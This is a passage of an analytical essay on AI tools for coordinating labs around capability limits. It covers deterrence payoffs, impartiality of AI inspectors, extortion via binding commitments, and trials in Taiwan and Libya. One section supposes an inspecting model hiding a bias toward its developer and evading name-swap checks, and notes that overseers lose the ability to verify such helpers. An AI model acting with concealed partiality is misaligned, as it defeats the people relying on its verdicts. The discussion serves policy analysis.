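Detection deters a breach only if it has consequences for the laboratory responsible. In the earlier game with *r* at 4, a laboratory gets 4 if it exceeds the limit alone and 3 if both keep to it. If the penalty is 5 and inspectors catch a breach with probability *d*, keeping to the limit is better when 4 − 5*d* is less than 3, so *d* must be above 20 per cent. With a penalty of 2, it must be above 50 per cent. With no penalty, even perfect detection can deter a breach only if the other laboratory would respond by exceeding the limit too.

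Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions. That might work for automatic steps, such as releasing money both parties had deposited. But the parties would first have to agree to give the system that power, which is as hard as agreeing on any other penalty. Setting the limit isn't a technical matter either. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

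### Whether the helper is impartial

An AI system that inspects AI laboratories would probably run on a model that one of them made. OpenAI has little reason to accept a verdict from Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic has little reason to accept one from a GPT model, unless both companies can check that the model has no hidden bias towards its developer. In most disputes, the parties could use a model from a company with no stake in the result, but here the companies with the best models have the most at stake.

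The companies could give the helper the same records twice with the names swapped and see whether its verdict changed. This would catch a crude preference, but a model might recognise its developer from the style of the code, or favour it only when the stakes were high. They could instead require helpers from several developers to agree. That protects against a bias that only one helper has, but not against mistakes they share, and Ballestero and colleagues found that different models give very similar answers.

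This agreement also has a problem of its own, because Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Near that threshold, people would be losing the ability to check the AI helper too. An older, weaker model might be easier to trust, but it would be worse at inspecting the new ones.

### Who gains from better coordination

Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power in ways that harm everyone else. A confidential negotiator that helps laboratories agree on a safety limit could also help them keep prices high, or choose a limit that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. If the laboratories published all their terms and kept only the evidence confidential, outsiders could object. This would not help against people planning a coup, because they would use the tool in secret from the start.

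Tools for making binding commitments could also be used to make threats. A laboratory could instruct an AI system to race ahead unless other laboratories accepted its terms, and the threat would be credible because nobody could withdraw it. If two laboratories did this with incompatible terms, both would race. Forethought warns of this kind of race to extort. It also warns that humanity could lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

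It nevertheless favours developing the safer tools early. One practical argument is that a group can usually build a helpful application on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous one may need everybody's consent. Somebody will probably build negotiation tools anyway, because businesses would pay for them. Early work by careful people might influence who gets access and what stays open to scrutiny.

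The internet is a reason to doubt that this will be enough. Many people expected it to make societies much better at coordinating, but it helped hostile factions form as well as helping strangers organise. AI could similarly make each faction excellent at coordinating internally without improving how factions deal with one another. The tools could also mature too late for this agreement, after the laboratories have crossed the dangerous thresholds. These arguments make it hard to infer that society would benefit just because users do, though neither shows that the tools would do net harm.

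### Trials with real institutions

Taiwan provides an early example of software in public decisions. In 2015, a public consultation on how to regulate Uber used Polis, a program in which people vote on one another's short statements. Polis uses fairly simple statistics, not a language model, to group people who vote alike and pick out statements with support across the groups. The government drew on the results in its later rules, an effect on policy that laboratory experiments on mediation can't show.

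During Libya's peace process in 2020, the United Nations mission there used software from the company Remesh to hold online discussions. Up to a thousand Libyans at a time could answer open questions and react to one another's answers. The software analysed the responses as they came in, so mediators could see how much support different views had.

Both exercises measured participation and opinion, and neither was compared with a similar negotiation without the software. They show that institutions can use such tools, but not that the tools changed the outcome. Libya's political talks later set national elections for 24 December 2021, but the elections did not take place. Better knowledge of what the public wanted did not make the rival authorities carry out the plan.

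No comparable trial in treaty work seems to have measured how an AI negotiator or inspector affected what states agreed to or did. Researchers could start with agreements that matter less than a limit on AI. For example, they could find neighbouring councils that are negotiating their first agreements to share equipment, offer an AI mediator to a random half of them, and check a year later which councils had kept their promises.
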